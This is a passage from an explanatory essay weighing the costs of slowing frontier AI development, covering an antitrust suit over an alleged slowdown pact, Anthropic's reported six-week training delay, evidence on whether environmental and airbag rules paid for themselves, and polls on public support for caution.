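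On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. On the consumers' theory, a joint slowdown harms customers by giving them worse products, even if every company keeps its competitive position. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have slowed anything down by agreement.

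Other critics suspect that the market leaders would profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that new companies would struggle to comply. If audits cost $50 million a year, for instance, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and half of revenue for one earning $100 million.

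These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Il Foglio itself mentions the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that both favoured banning alcohol sales on Sundays, one for its profits and the other for its principles. A rule can enrich its supporters and still protect the public. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, makes the stronger point that a company can slow down without anyone's approval if it wants to. It would bear the whole competitive loss alone, and how much of that loss it accepts is a fair measure of how much it values the added safety.

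Even companies willing to accept a speed limit on AI would find it hard to check on one another. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares such a limit with the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

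In November, Anthropic accepted some loss on its own by postponing pretraining of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued and will make up for part of the delay.

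The independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would lose as much progress as a 12-week stop would have the year before.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors who expected serious damage to profits would probably have sold. Buyers may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or they may have liked the regulation Amodei proposed in the same essay, as the critics would predict. They may also have been reacting to other news, so one day's price is weak evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can't check how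 much without knowing what the company would otherwise have earned.

### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

Economists have argued for decades about whether environmental rules can be a free lunch, and they have far more data than anyone has on AI. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict, well-designed rules can prompt innovations that save a company more than it spends on complying. Pollution is often material that the company paid for and then wasted. Managers have limited time and information, so a rule can direct their attention to savings they had overlooked. On this account, many companies start well inside the frontier.

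Porter and van der Linde give the example of Raytheon, an electronics company that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but then found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered operating costs and improved the product. Porter and van der Linde also cite a study of 181 waste-prevention measures at chemical plants, only one of which raised costs overall.

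Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They accepted that such cases exist but denied that they are common. A company can adopt a money-saving process without any law, so a law that forces it to change will usually make it worse off. Success stories are also a biased sample. The 181 measures, for example, were ones the plants had chosen to carry out, and they leave out those the plants had rejected as too expensive. Palmer and her colleagues contacted managers at several companies that Porter and van der Linde had praised. The managers agreed that a particular rule sometimes paid for itself, but insisted that environmental regulation as a whole was a significant net cost. In government survey data, the savings came to less than 2% of what American companies and others spent on controlling pollution.

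Later research mostly supports a weaker version of Porter's idea, that rules stimulate innovation that recovers part of their cost. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) studied about 4,200 facilities in seven industrialised countries. Stricter policy led to more environmental research, which improved business performance, but not enough to offset the direct burden of the rules. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of American factories and estimated that air-quality rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants in regulated areas by 4.8%. However, Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive during a period of unusually strict regulation.

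A negative alignment tax is therefore possible but shouldn't be the default expectation. Environmental rules also had an advantage over many AI safeguards, because cutting waste directly saves a factory money. The rules may still have been justified even when they weren't free. Palmer and her colleagues asked who pays for clean air, and they thought it could be well worth the price.

### What airbags cost and whom they saved

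Regulators could compare the cost of requiring airbags with the number of lives saved. The earlier figure of $1.2 million per life may be too low, because the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that frontal airbags saved fewer lives than that figure assumes, 2,790 in 2017. At the same yearly cost, that is about $2.2 million per life, still far below what US agencies consider worth paying.

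The later parts of the rule produced less health per dollar than the first part. John Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Cost-effectiveness of Air Bags by Seating Position* (1997) that a driver's airbag cost $24,000 for each additional year of healthy life. They estimated that adding one for the front passenger cost $61,000 per year of healthy life, partly because that seat is often empty.

Airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. Regulators responded by allowing less forceful airbags, and manufacturers improved the designs. They could do this because crashes are common enough to count. A regulator trying to assess the benefits and harms of a safeguard against an AI catastrophe would have no such record to work from.

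### What people choose in surveys

Researchers can use surveys to ask the public to make a trade-off directly. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, by Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022), reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. The researchers asked how much it mattered that people could understand an AI system's decisions, and varied the stakes and whether the system was distributing a scarce resource. Participants valued interpretability across many uses, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

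The researchers then made participants choose between interpretability and accuracy. Participants put accuracy first, especially when the stakes were high and resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them care about interpretability. Someone might demand an explanation of how a hospital's AI allocates its last beds, for example, but give it up if a system that can't be explained would save more patients. Asking only about interpretability would not have revealed this preference. But participants had to accept a conflict that Rudin thinks is often unnecessary, so their answers don't show that they would choose a black box over an equally accurate readable model.

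Polls about the speed of AI development find that large majorities favor caution. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Given a choice, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults later that year. In that poll, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

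The wording of both polls probably increased support for caution. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. The other poll offered proof of safety as a condition, and few people will say they prefer something unproven. Neither poll measured how much delay people would accept. Someone who favours slower development in general could still oppose delaying new medicines by two years to lower the risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%.

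People who answer a survey also don't have to give anything up to get what they choose. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared what people said they would pay for various goods with what they or others paid when the money was real. Across 28 studies, the median stated value was 35% higher than the actual one. The gap could be larger or smaller for AI, where choosing caution means giving up a product that doesn't exist yet.

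American car buyers once had to choose whether to pay extra for safety. General Motors offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s, long before the law required them, and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Weak marketing may have been partly to blame, and few drivers knew how well airbags worked.
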